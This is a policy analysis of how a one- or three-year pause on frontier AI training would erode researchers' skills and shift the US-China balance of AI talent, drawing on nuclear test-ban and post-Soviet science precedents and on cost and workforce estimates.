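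For a study described in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The weapons designers had detailed computer models of explosions, but the models left out some of the physics, and designers adjusted them after each nuclear test. They thought a prediction pretty good if the real explosion came within 25% of it. Knowing when to trust the model took judgement, which younger designers picked up by working beside older ones. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and gave up. The designers estimated that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

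Pretraining researchers depend on full-size runs much as weapons designers depend on tests to check their simulations. During a one-year halt that allowed small experiments, the researchers could keep experimenting but could not check their results at full size.

The history of the first atomic bomb suggests that written knowledge can achieve little by itself. By early 1943 physicists already understood the basic idea and could calculate roughly how powerful a bomb would be. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. According to MacKenzie, the Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design and ended up redoing much of the work. A laboratory that kept its code and records through a halt but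 lost its team might be in a similar position.

There are good reasons to discount some of this. MacKenzie acknowledges that many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a motive to describe their judgement as irreplaceable. He also accepts that a country starting again would gain a lot from knowing that the task is possible and from related civilian technology. Most importantly, he is considering a break of about two generations. After a three-year halt, almost everyone who trained models in 2026 would still be of working age, and companies would have kept running large computing clusters for their customers. AI developers would therefore face rusty skills and scattered teams, which should be much quicker to repair than the loss MacKenzie describes.

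Nobody appears to have measured how fast people lose the skill of training large models. The best general evidence is a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped doing it. Performance hardly changed at first. After more than a year without practice it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person scored about as low as the weakest 8% had at the start. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. But the people in these studies had usually learned the task in a training course, whereas frontier researchers have practised theirs for years. People also generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The review gives a reason to expect noticeable decay within a year, but it isn't enough to estimate how much.

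Departures would probably do more damage than forgetting. At the turnover rates given earlier, a team of 200 would lose about 57 to 90 people over three years even if the halt drove nobody away. New staff normally learn by working with existing staff on the next training run. A laboratory could hire replacements during a halt, but it couldn't give them that experience.

### American weapons designers after the last nuclear test

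The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. It kept its weapons laboratories open, and the people who had designed and tested bombs turned to computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments to check that the existing weapons still worked. The government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on this work for ten years. This is the closest precedent for a government paying specialists while their main work is stopped.

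Congress soon worried that the expertise was disappearing anyway and set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), often called the Chiles Commission after its chairman. Its members met more than 1,000 staff in discussion groups and received 5,733 completed questionnaires. They concluded that the programme needed action soon, though it was not in crisis.

The commission's main concern was the age of the weapons workforce. More than 34% of it was over 50, compared with slightly over 20% of all American scientists and engineers. At Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, more than 60% of the people who designed the nuclear components were between 50 and 65. The commission thought a new designer needed at least five years working beside experienced ones, so the laboratories had little time left to train replacements.

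The test ban was only part of the cause. The end of the Cold War had reduced the work, and managers responded by hiring very few people and encouraging older staff to retire early. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes weapon components, hired 60 people and lost over 1,200.

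Frontier AI staff are much younger, so retirement would not be a problem in a three-year halt, but a hiring freeze would be. A laboratory that hired nobody for three years would restart without any junior researchers who knew its systems, and would have to teach many newcomers during its first big training run in years.

The weapons laboratories were also slow to find new ways of teaching. A nuclear test used to show whether a designer had learned the job, and nothing had yet replaced it. Los Alamos began a formal course in weapons design in October 1996, four years after the last test. Sandia, the engineering laboratory, began a two-year programme for new staff in October 1998 with twelve people. At that pace, an AI laboratory would not start its course until after a three-year halt had ended.

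Money and a sense of purpose did not solve the staffing problem quickly. The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate that the weapons complex had "deep morale and personnel problems". GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted about 10,200 critically skilled workers in fiscal year 2003, about 37% of them older than 51. That group differs from the one the commission studied, but these figures give no sign that the workforce had become younger.

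On the technical side the programme looks more successful. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore laboratory, describes scientists learning to read test data from the 1950s and 1960s and to look after weapons they couldn't test. Designers there later told him they had great confidence in the stockpile, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. However, they were judging their own work, and judging whether old designs still functioned. In *Without Testing*, a Los Alamos paper, Martz (2014) points out that designing new weapons had kept designers skilled, and that this work ended too. An AI laboratory would want to build something new when the halt ended, so I would treat the weapons programme as good evidence that people can keep up their understanding of existing systems, but weak evidence that they would be ready to build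 the next one.

The commission also found no plan for calling back people who had left weapons work, even those who had moved to another job at the same site. It proposed a small reserve of former staff, modelled on the military reserves, whose members are paid to stay available and train regularly.

The United States kept these skills partly so it could resume testing if the test-ban treaty collapsed. In a mutual AI halt, Washington and Beijing would have the same reason to keep their training teams ready. Doing so would make it easier for either government to abandon the halt suddenly, and each would probably be suspicious of the other's preparations.

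### What happened to Soviet scientists when the money stopped

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its scientists had far less protection. In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27% of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) reports that a few years later many researchers were receiving tiny salaries and some went unpaid for long periods. It cites Russian government estimates that by 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, 31% in industrial research and 35% in higher education.

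Many leading scientists took posts in the United States and Europe, while thousands of others left science altogether, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli followed over 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in the top Soviet journals and found that those who emigrated were younger, more often men and more productive than those who stayed. Arrivals of Russian scientists in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s and continued for several years, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014).

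Mathematics is the best-studied field. Nearly 10% of active Soviet mathematicians moved outside the former Soviet Union after 1992, according to *Which Peers Matter?* (Borjas and Doran, 2014). The paper examines how their departure affected the mathematicians who stayed. This is hard to measure because people may leave places that are already declining, so Borjas and Doran used the fact that Jewish mathematicians, who had faced discrimination, had stronger reasons to leave. Mathematicians who had many Jewish colleagues in the 1980s lost more colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own work.

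Losing colleagues did not consistently harm the average mathematician. Those whose topics lost more people published about 7% more papers for every extra 10 percentage points of departures, probably because they had less competition for jobs and journal space. But mathematicians with the top 5% of collaborators published 8% fewer papers for every 10% of their collaborators who left.

A frontier training team is more like that top group than the average mathematician, since its members are highly selected and work together on a single product. Running a large training job also takes a team, whereas a mathematician can finish a proof alone. The loss to a training team could therefore be larger than 8%, although that figure is based on papers, which are a very different measure of output.

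#### The Soros grants

In 1993 the financier George Soros paid $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union. To distribute the money quickly, his foundation accepted basic scientists who had published three papers in approved journals between 1988 and 1993 and met a few other conditions. Ganguli used this rule to compare otherwise very similar scientists. For example, a physicist with three papers could qualify if the earliest came out in 1988, but would just miss if it came out in 1987.

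For scientists near the cut-off, the grant added about 4.8 papers from 1994 to 2002 to the 3.5 they would otherwise have published. It also raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002, Ganguli's measure of staying in science, by 40 percentage points from 50%. The exact sizes are uncertain because many eligible people never applied. Qualifying raised the chance of getting the money by only about 15 percentage points, so she had to scale up a small difference between people on either side of the cut-off. A simpler comparison, which counts everyone who was eligible, gives a 20% increase in papers a year. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, also reports that the grants more than doubled publications for scientists near the cut-off and had lasting effects.

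The results for Moscow are more relevant to AI. Scientists there had more jobs to choose from outside science and more sources of research money, and the grant had no detectable effect on whether they stayed in science. It did reduce emigration by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who kept publishing. An idled AI researcher in San Francisco or Shenzhen would have far better alternatives than a Moscow scientist had in 1993, so a modest payment would probably do little to keep them.

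Soros's foundation also gave about 2,000 leading scientists an extra $1,000 each to share with their teams. These scientists published about 8% more than similar scientists who didn't receive the money, but were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive enough for foreign institutions to want them later. A laboratory or government that paid for good research during a halt could lose researchers in the same way, since people who keep their skills up remain attractive to exempt laboratories abroad.

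Soros meant the money as a stopgap until other donors provided permanent support. About three years later, Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* reported that they had not. Emergency funding for AI researchers could have the same problem if governments planned for one year and then extended the halt.

#### Keeping weapons scientists busy

Western governments particularly feared that Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for hostile states. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It funded civilian research projects that employed former weapons scientists, paying for equipment and travel and sending salaries directly to project staff.

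Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do, but the result suggests that paying scientists for other work can reduce the temptation to leave.

The centre was trying to move scientists away from their old specialism. If a government copied it, fewer researchers would emigrate, but pretraining researchers would still lose their skills unless their projects were close to their old work.

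### What laboratories and governments could offer

The most direct tool is a retention grant, a payment that researchers receive only if they stay. A laboratory could pay in cash or in new shares that vest over the following years. Shares save the laboratory cash, but they lose value when the halt pushes the share price down, which is when people are most likely to leave. The laboratory could also tie part of the payment to the day training resumes, but researchers might discount that part heavily because nobody could promise them a date.

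The table uses the earlier worked example to give a rough cost, in millions of dollars, of keeping a team of 200 for the length of the halt. Suppose everyone on the team has that example's invented pay and outside offer, and the laboratory pays each of them just enough to make staying as good as leaving. It also rents 2,000 chips at $2.50 an hour so the team can do whatever research the halt allows.

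| Item | One-year halt | Three-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of $500,000 a year | 100 | 300 |
| Retention grants if the share price holds | 0 | 200 |
| Retention grants if the share price falls 30% | 60 | 380 |
| Chips | 44 | 131 |
| Total | 144 to 204 | 631 to 811 |

Over three years, the total comes to between $1.1 million and $1.4 million a year per researcher. Anthropic could afford that, but a start-up with no revenue from existing models probably couldn't.

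These totals depend heavily on outside pay. If it fell by a fifth, as in the earlier example, and the share price stayed the same, the three-year grants would cost about $20 million instead of $200 million. But a few stars could cost more than everyone else. If ten of the 200 each needed an extra $10 million a year, that would add $100 million a year, as much as the whole team's salaries.

A retention grant keeps people and their knowledge of the laboratory's systems, but it does not maintain their skills if they spend three years waiting. They also need suitable work to keep those skills.

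Laboratories could redeploy staff during a halt, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they moved people to safety and security work during the 2026 pauses. How well this preserves skills depends on the job. Infrastructure engineers who run clusters for customers would still deal with failing chips and overloaded networks. Researchers who make existing models cheaper to run would use some of the engineering skills that training requires, and evaluators would keep studying how models behave. Pretraining researchers would lose the most, because none of these jobs involves judging whether a result from a small model will hold at full size.

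The one-year halt described earlier would allow small training runs, which would keep pretraining researchers in practice at designing models and reading results. Laboratories could ask them to write down predictions for larger models during the halt. Checking those predictions when training resumed would at least show who had kept their judgement. Even in the three-year halt, governments could make an exception for inspected runs that retrained an old model of known ability. Such runs would give the whole team practice without producing a stronger model, although engineers would surely learn things that would help with the next one.

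A laboratory could temporarily second researchers to a university or a government. Government inspection work would suit them, but US law generally forbids a company to supplement a federal employee's salary, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000. A researcher used to earning several times that would have to take a large pay cut or get a special arrangement from Congress. University posts raise fewer legal problems, but the shortage of chips there would limit which skills researchers could practise.

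Former staff could form a reserve and agree to come back for a few weeks each year, in the way the Chiles Commission proposed. Paying 200 of them $6,000 a day for 20 days would cost a laboratory $24 million a year, far less than keeping them full-time. They would see their old colleagues and keep up with changes in the code. Their new employers might object, especially if those employers compete with the laboratory.

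**Public salaries.** A government that ordered a halt might feel obliged to pay the people it put out of work. Paying $500,000 a year to each of the 3,000 to 7,000 people a mutual halt might idle would cost $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. That is less than the weapons programme's annual budget in the 1990s, which paid for much more than salaries. I doubt many legislatures would approve salaries that high for people who are already rich. A government would more plausibly pay a few hundred specialists, as the White committee advised Texas to do after the Super Collider was cancelled.

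A laboratory would probably combine several of these measures. Cash would matter most to people with good outside offers, while the quality of the permitted research would matter more to those who no longer need the money. The laboratory would have to start early, because teams can break up within months.

### Whether AI systems make keeping people less important

If AI models could do most of the work of building better models, a laboratory could lose many of its researchers and still restart quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

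It would be wrong to conclude that the laboratory could do without 26% of its staff, because supervision takes time. Let $f$ be the share of work that AI leads, and let $c$ be the time needed to supervise a task as a fraction of the time a person would need to do it. A team of 200 could then do the same work with

$$N = 200\,\big[(1-f) + cf\big]$$

people. With $f = 0.26$ and supervision that takes no time at all, $N$ is 148. If supervising takes a quarter of the time, it is 161, and if it takes half, 174. So if Anthropic's figure is accurate and applies to frontier training, the laboratory could lose somewhere between 26 and 52 of the 200 without doing less, provided that the people who left were the ones whose work Claude could lead.

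OpenAI also announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it presumably expects to train stronger models before then, which a halt would forbid.

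There is less independent evidence, and it is less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. That is only two cases, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the agents succeeded at the work that people can specify but failed at the work that requires judgement, as one would expect if tacit knowledge matters.

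Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased programmers' activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If the gap is similar in AI laboratories, a measure of how much work the models lead would overstate how many people they can replace.

How much the models could help would also depend on the terms of the halt, since a ban on tool use like OpenAI's in September would take away most of that help. Even if the rules allowed tool use, the models would improve only through engineers' work on the software around them.

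I think current AI systems make up for the loss of junior engineers much better than for the loss of senior researchers. A laboratory with a limited retention budget should therefore spend most of it on the people who decide what to try and whether to believe the results. The same systems would also let a small group of senior researchers who emigrated start again elsewhere with fewer engineers, so a country trying to keep its lead would have more reason to worry about a few such departures than before 2026.

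Laboratories could also use their models to record what people know before they leave. Staff could talk through the decisions they made in the last large run while a model compared their account with the logs, and newcomers could later query the record. This would probably capture much of what staff know about the laboratory's own systems, such as the reasons for odd pieces of code, but less of the judgement that the weapons designer couldn't put into his textbook.

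## How the two countries' researchers would compare when training resumes

Retention grants can limit a laboratory's losses, but each country would also gain graduates and immigrants during a halt and lose emigrants. A simple formula adds these up:

$$U = (P + G + A - E - L)\times k$$

$U$ is the number of usable researchers a country has on the day training resumes.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
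| $P$ | Researchers working in the country when the halt begins |
| $G$ | New graduates who enter the field during the halt |
| $A$ | Researchers who arrive from abroad |
| $E$ | Researchers who emigrate |
| $L$ | Researchers who leave AI for other work |
| $k$ | The share of their skill that people keep, from 0 to 1 |

Suppose a country starts with 1,000 researchers, gains 200 graduates and 20 arrivals, and loses 40 researchers to other countries and 80 to other fields. It then has 1,100 researchers. If they keep 70% of their skill, they are equivalent to 770 researchers from before the halt.

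The formula's biggest weakness is that it gives everyone the same weight, so a new graduate counts as much as someone who has led three large training runs. This affects the comparison between the two countries.

### How fast Chinese researchers have left the United States

The best evidence on emigration is the group of 100 Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced from 2019 to 2025. Thirteen left US institutions, ten of them for China. If the same fraction leaves every year, and a share $n$ has gone after six years, the yearly rate is

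$$r = 1-(1-n)^{1/6}.$$

This gives 2.3% a year for all departures and 1.7% a year for moves to China.

Another figure is roughly consistent with this. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc đón làn sóng 'chảy máu chất xám ngược' từ Mỹ*, a Vietnamese summary of an article in The Diplomat, reports that 81% of Chinese researchers who earned American doctorates on temporary visas were still in the United States ten years later. That means about 2.1% left each year, although the figure covers every field of science.

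The table applies these rates to 1,000 China-born researchers in the United States.

| | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Move to China at the old rate | 17 | 51 |
| Leave the United States at the old rate | 23 | 67 |
| Move to China at three times the old rate | 52 | 149 |
| Leave the United States at three times the old rate | 69 | 193 |

The tripling is an assumption, and no study supports that exact number. Departures of scientists of Chinese descent did almost triple, but over eleven years, from 2010 to 2021, and partly because there were more such scientists. In a mutual halt, the estimate may be too high, because Chinese laboratories couldn't offer frontier training either. It could be too low if American laboratories dismissed many foreign staff after the government abolished the 60-day grace period.

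The 100 researchers all had papers at one conference in 2019, and 40 of the 87 who stayed were professors by 2025, so they are also not a sample of frontier laboratory staff. Because the group is so small, chance alone leaves a range of about 30 to 90 per 1,000 for the number who would move to China over three years at the old rate.

If half of the 3,000 to 7,000 people a mutual halt might idle are in the United States, and a third of that half went to college in China, then that group numbers about 500 to 1,200. Over three years, 26 to 60 of them would move to China at the old rate, and 74 to 173 at the tripled rate. Even 173 people would be fewer than one frontier team.

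### The inputs for a mutual halt

A mutual halt is still hypothetical. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the agreement wouldn't affect the competition between the two countries.

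The calculation uses conference authors as a stand-in for frontier researchers. The proportions matter more than the totals. Some inputs are data and others are guesses.

The Carnegie Endowment traced about 3,510 conference authors working in the United States and 4,170 in China. Digital Science puts the student share of AI researchers at 30% in the West and 47% in China. Removing students at those rates leaves a starting number of about 2,460 experienced researchers in the United States and 2,210 in China, so China's lead among conference authors may consist entirely of students. But the rates describe all active AI researchers and may not fit this group.

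**New graduates.** If a doctorate takes five years, about a fifth of the students finish each year, which is 211 people in the United States and 392 in China. A three-year halt would barely change these numbers, because almost all of the students who would finish during it have already started their degrees.

**Arrivals and emigrants.** For the United States, applying the 2.3% rate to the two-thirds of experienced researchers who took their first degrees abroad gives 37 emigrants a year. The calculation assumes the same number of arrivals, because recent tracking found about as many top AI researchers entering the country as leaving. For China, applying the 1.7% rate to the roughly 1,280 experienced researchers who have Chinese first degrees and work abroad gives 22 returnees a year, 15 of them from the United States. Nobody seems to have measured how many established researchers leave China,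 so the calculation uses a guess of 1% a year, which also gives 22 emigrants.

**People leaving AI.** The calculation assumes that 3% of AI researchers leave the field in a one-year halt and 15% in a three-year halt. About 60% of the physicists who lost their jobs when Congress cancelled the Super Collider were unemployed or working outside the field when researchers counted them. AI researchers have far better job prospects, so the three-year figure is a quarter of the physicists' 60%.

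**Skill kept.** The calculation uses 90% after one year and 70% after three, in both countries. Both figures are guesses.

### The results of the one-year and three-year cases

| | US, one year | China, one year | US, three years | China, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 2,460 | 2,212 | 2,460 | 2,212 |
| New graduates | +211 | +392 | +632 | +1,177 |
| Arrivals | +37 | +22 | +109 | +66 |
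| Emigrants | −37 | −22 | −109 | −66 |
| People leaving AI | −74 | −66 | −369 | −332 |
| Total before skill loss | 2,597 | 2,538 | 2,723 | 3,057 |
| Share of skill kept | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Usable researchers | 2,337 | 2,284 | 1,906 | 2,140 |

(The exact digits are there so that readers can check the sums. The estimates aren't nearly that precise.)

After a one-year halt, the United States would still be slightly ahead. After a three-year halt, China would have about 12% more usable researchers.

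Loss of skill weakens each country's research workforce more than anything else does. In the three-year case, it is equivalent to losing 817 people in the United States and 917 in China. But if both countries lose skill equally fast, it doesn't change which one is ahead. Roughly the same is true of people leaving AI.

Graduates affect the comparison most. Over three years China would gain 545 more of them than the United States, more than twice the initial American lead of 248. Returnees barely change the comparison at the old rate, because arrivals and departures cancel out in both countries. That result partly follows from the assumptions, but even tripling American departures would change the three-year gap by only about 200 usable researchers.

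The next table gives China's pool as a multiple of the American pool. A number above 1 means that China is ahead.

| Case | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Mutual halt, American departures at the old rate | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Mutual halt, American departures tripled | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Halt in the United States only, American departures tripled | 1.16 | 1.97 |

In the last row, Chinese researchers keep training models, so they keep all their skill and none leave AI. After three years, China would have almost twice as many usable researchers as the United States. Emigration is the same as in the row above, so nearly all of that advantage comes from the Chinese researchers' continued practice. An American halt that China didn't join would therefore be far worse for the American position than a mutual one, even if very few people moved.

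#### How much a new graduate is worth

In the three-year case with departures at the old rate, China leads only if a new graduate counts for more than about 39% of an experienced researcher. Below that, China's extra graduates don't make up for America's larger number of experienced people. In the one-year case, China doesn't catch up even if a graduate counts as much as an experienced researcher.

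DeepSeek has built strong models mostly with people who trained in China, which is some reason to value graduates highly. The Hoover Institution counted 223 researchers behind the company's first five papers and 356 behind the first seven, so it added about 130 people in roughly a year. But DeepSeek's staff learned by working on one model after another, and nobody could do that during a halt. American nuclear laboratories estimated that a newcomer had to work beside experienced designers for five years to become useful.

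After a three-year ban on algorithm research, the true value of a new graduate could easily be below 39%. It would probably rise quickly once training resumed, so China's larger number of graduates might help more in the second year after a halt than on the first day.

If American departures tripled, China would lead after three years even without counting new graduates, but only by about 80 people before accounting for skill loss.

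### Why returnees and team leaders count for more than their number

A researcher who moves from an American laboratory to a Chinese one changes the gap between the two countries' researcher numbers by two, because the United States loses one and China gains one. A researcher who moves to London or joins a bank changes it by one.

This explains most of the effect of tripled departures. Over three years, about 204 more people would leave the United States than at the old rate, 84 of them for China. Those 84 widen the gap by 168, and the other 120 widen it by 120. A government that wanted to limit the shift would do best to let a Chinese researcher stay, but persuading them to take a job in Canada would be better than doing nothing.

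A headcount also doesn't measure what a team leader adds. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, was one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's group. His company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models and other Chinese models. According to VietTimes, Tencent merged its language-model and multimodal departments in July 2026 and put Yao Shunyu, who had come from OpenAI, in charge of both.

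China probably has few such posts. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. If each has five people who could lead a large run, the whole country has 60. Four of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees founded companies or took leadership roles at large technology firms. If the same share of the 128 people who would move to China in the tripled three-year case became leaders, China would gain about 51. Its total pool would grow by about 4%, but the number of people able to lead a large run could nearly double.

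That is the most favourable case for China. Those four returnees came back while the industry was growing quickly, and companies would have fewer senior posts to fill during a halt. The strongest candidates also tended to turn down offers from earlier Chinese programmes, so the people who returned might include fewer leaders than this.

Leaders can also move between Chinese companies, which the formula doesn't count. According to ChinaTechNews, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. One was Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's basic research on images and now heads Tencent's multimodal team. His move didn't change China's total, but ByteDance had to replace him. Other senior staff left the technology giants to start specialised companies or to help traditional industries use AI. Some of them may no longer work on frontier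 training, so China may already have been losing frontier researchers before any halt.

Counting by country also misses moves to Chinese companies' American offices. Seed has listed 71 jobs in San Jose, San Diego and Seattle, and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, has listed about 16 in San Francisco, according to UDN. An idled researcher could join a Chinese company without leaving California and would still count in the American pool. The American halt would apply to that office too, but the researcher would be working for a Chinese company when training resumed.

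### Whether a halt would favour one country

#### The case for China

China produces far more scientists and engineers than the United States. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, while American universities awarded about 500,000, according to 凤凰网. In Carnegie's group, 5,903 authors earned their first degrees in China and 1,369 in the United States. People who expect a halt to help China also point to China's limits on leaving the country and to American visa rules.

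The graduates are the strongest part of this argument, provided they are useful enough on the day training resumes. Limits on leaving matter much less. If no researcher emigrated from China during a three-year halt, the country would have only 46 more usable researchers, or about 2%. The same limits may discourage people from returning. If returns fell by half, China would lose 23 usable researchers, half of that gain.

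American visa rules could matter more, because they affect a much larger foreign workforce. If they caused departures to triple, the gap after three years would grow from 234 usable researchers to about 436.

#### The case for the United States

American laboratories have kept most of their Chinese staff despite good offers from elsewhere. A person familiar with Seed told the technology news site Rest of World that the team tries to offer 50% more than OpenAI or Anthropic when a candidate has offers from both. Three Chinese researchers in the United States told the same site that they would prefer an American employer if the pay were equal, UDN reports. They cited work-life balance and the chance to work on the most advanced models.

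Three people are too few to show much, and a halt would remove the second of their reasons. American companies would also have more money to keep people. UDN cites a research estimate that six leading Chinese AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, says Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom. But a headhunter who recruits for Chinese laboratories says the pay gap is the main obstacle. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal compares an average of about $203,000 per employee at MiniMax with base salaries of $250,000 to $445,000 at OpenAI, not counting shares. MiniMax's figure covers its whole staff, so the gap for top researchers could be much smaller. Ma and the headhunter could both be right if a few top researchers receive Silicon Valley pay and most other people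 don't.

It is less clear that the United States could catch up through immigration. To match China after three years at the old departure rate, it would need 334 more experienced researchers. That is 111 a year on top of the 37 already arriving, or about four times the current number. The traced group has 411 authors with first degrees from India, and only 10% of them work there, according to Hindustan Times. The United States would need almost as many new researchers as the whole Indian group working abroad, many of whom are probably in America already. The Carnegie Endowment also found that the share of Indian researchers choosing the United States has fallen since 2022.

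A better argument for the United States is that the conference data miss many of its strongest researchers, who work at companies and rarely publish. If the data undercount experienced American researchers by 16% and count Chinese ones correctly, the two countries would be level after three years. An undercount of that size seems quite possible, although Chinese companies also employ researchers who rarely publish.

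#### The case that a halt changes little

In the three-year mutual halt, China ends up 12% ahead at the old departure rate, compared with 10% ahead if there were no halt. A mutual halt would shrink both countries' pools of researchers by more than a third but hardly change the ratio between them.

China has been gaining on the United States for years. The number of AI researchers in China for each one in the United States doubled from 0.58 in 2022 to 1.19 in 2025, based on the shares in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The Economist projects that China could have twice as many AI researchers as the United States by 2028 if current trends continue, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. These figures include students, which partly explains why they are more favourable to China than the calculation is. Even so, most of the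 gain China made between the start and end of a halt would have happened without the halt.

Computer chips may also matter more than either country's researchers. In November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, expects the rule to raise costs for Chinese AI companies and slow them down. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, although he has an interest in presenting the restrictions as a success.

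If he is right, gaining or losing a few hundred researchers would make little difference on the first day, because China wouldn't have enough chips to use all of its researchers on frontier runs. But a long halt could weaken the American advantage. Paul Triolo, a China analyst at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge, told NPR that Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand now but that this could start to change in 2027. Unless the halt also covered chip production, three years would give them time to catch up.

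The claim that a halt changes little therefore holds up well for a one-year mutual halt, and fairly well for a three-year mutual halt in which few people leave the United States. It fails if only the United States stops, or if researchers in one country keep much more of their skill than those in the other.

### Which policies would change the result most

The next table starts from the three-year mutual halt, with American departures at the old rate and China ahead by 234 usable researchers. Each row changes one assumption.

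| Change | Effect on China's lead |
|---|---|
| US researchers keep 80% of their skill, and Chinese researchers 70% | Falls by 272 |
| A fee on post-study work cuts the number of foreign graduates who stay in the United States by 79% | Rises by 231 |
| Visa rules triple departures from the United States | Rises by 202 |
| Retention pay cuts the share of US researchers leaving AI from 15% to 5% | Falls by 172 |
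| The United States doubles its arrivals of experienced researchers | Falls by 76 |
| China stops all emigration | Rises by 46 |

Keeping skills in use has the largest effect and is the only change in the table that would put the United States ahead on its own. A government could keep skills in use by allowing inspected training runs that reproduce an old model. But under a mutual halt, China would probably insist on the same permission. If researchers in both countries kept 80% of their skill, China's lead would rise slightly, to 267. Both countries would still be better off, because each would have more usable researchers than they would without these runs.

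The fee on post-study work ranks second partly because of a pessimistic estimate. The fee's opponents cite the 79% fall, which is for a higher charge than DHS has proposed. The calculation also assumes that two-thirds of new graduates at American universities are foreign. AI companies could afford to pay the fee for the people they wanted, so the real loss would probably be much smaller. The United States could still lose many graduates quickly, because the fee would apply to students about to finish.

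Limits on new students would take longer to matter. Ma recommends revoking the order from Trump's first term that restricts some Chinese graduate students, according to 凤凰网. Someone who began a doctorate on the first day of a three-year halt would finish about two years after training resumed, so revoking the order would mostly help the United States in the 2030s. Master's students would start work sooner. The same delay applies to a July rule limiting student visas to four years, which *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) describes as a worry for Chinese students. The limit appears to be part of the rule that a federal court blocked in September. Many doctorates take longer than four years, so the limit could also affect students already in the country if it came into force.

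Retention pay works more quickly, and American laboratories can start it without a change in the law. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms have similarly been giving engineers shares to keep them. If both countries cut the proportion of researchers leaving AI from 15% to 5%, most of the American gain relative to China would disappear.

The most useful policies for the United States would be ones China couldn't easily copy. About 97% of the traced authors working in China also took their first degrees there, so China has few foreign researchers to lose and would gain little from visa rules to keep them. The United States has many, and could let those who lose their jobs stay for the length of the halt. If departures tripled, a rule that returned them to the old rate would keep about 200 people from leaving over three years, 84 of whom would otherwise have gone to China.
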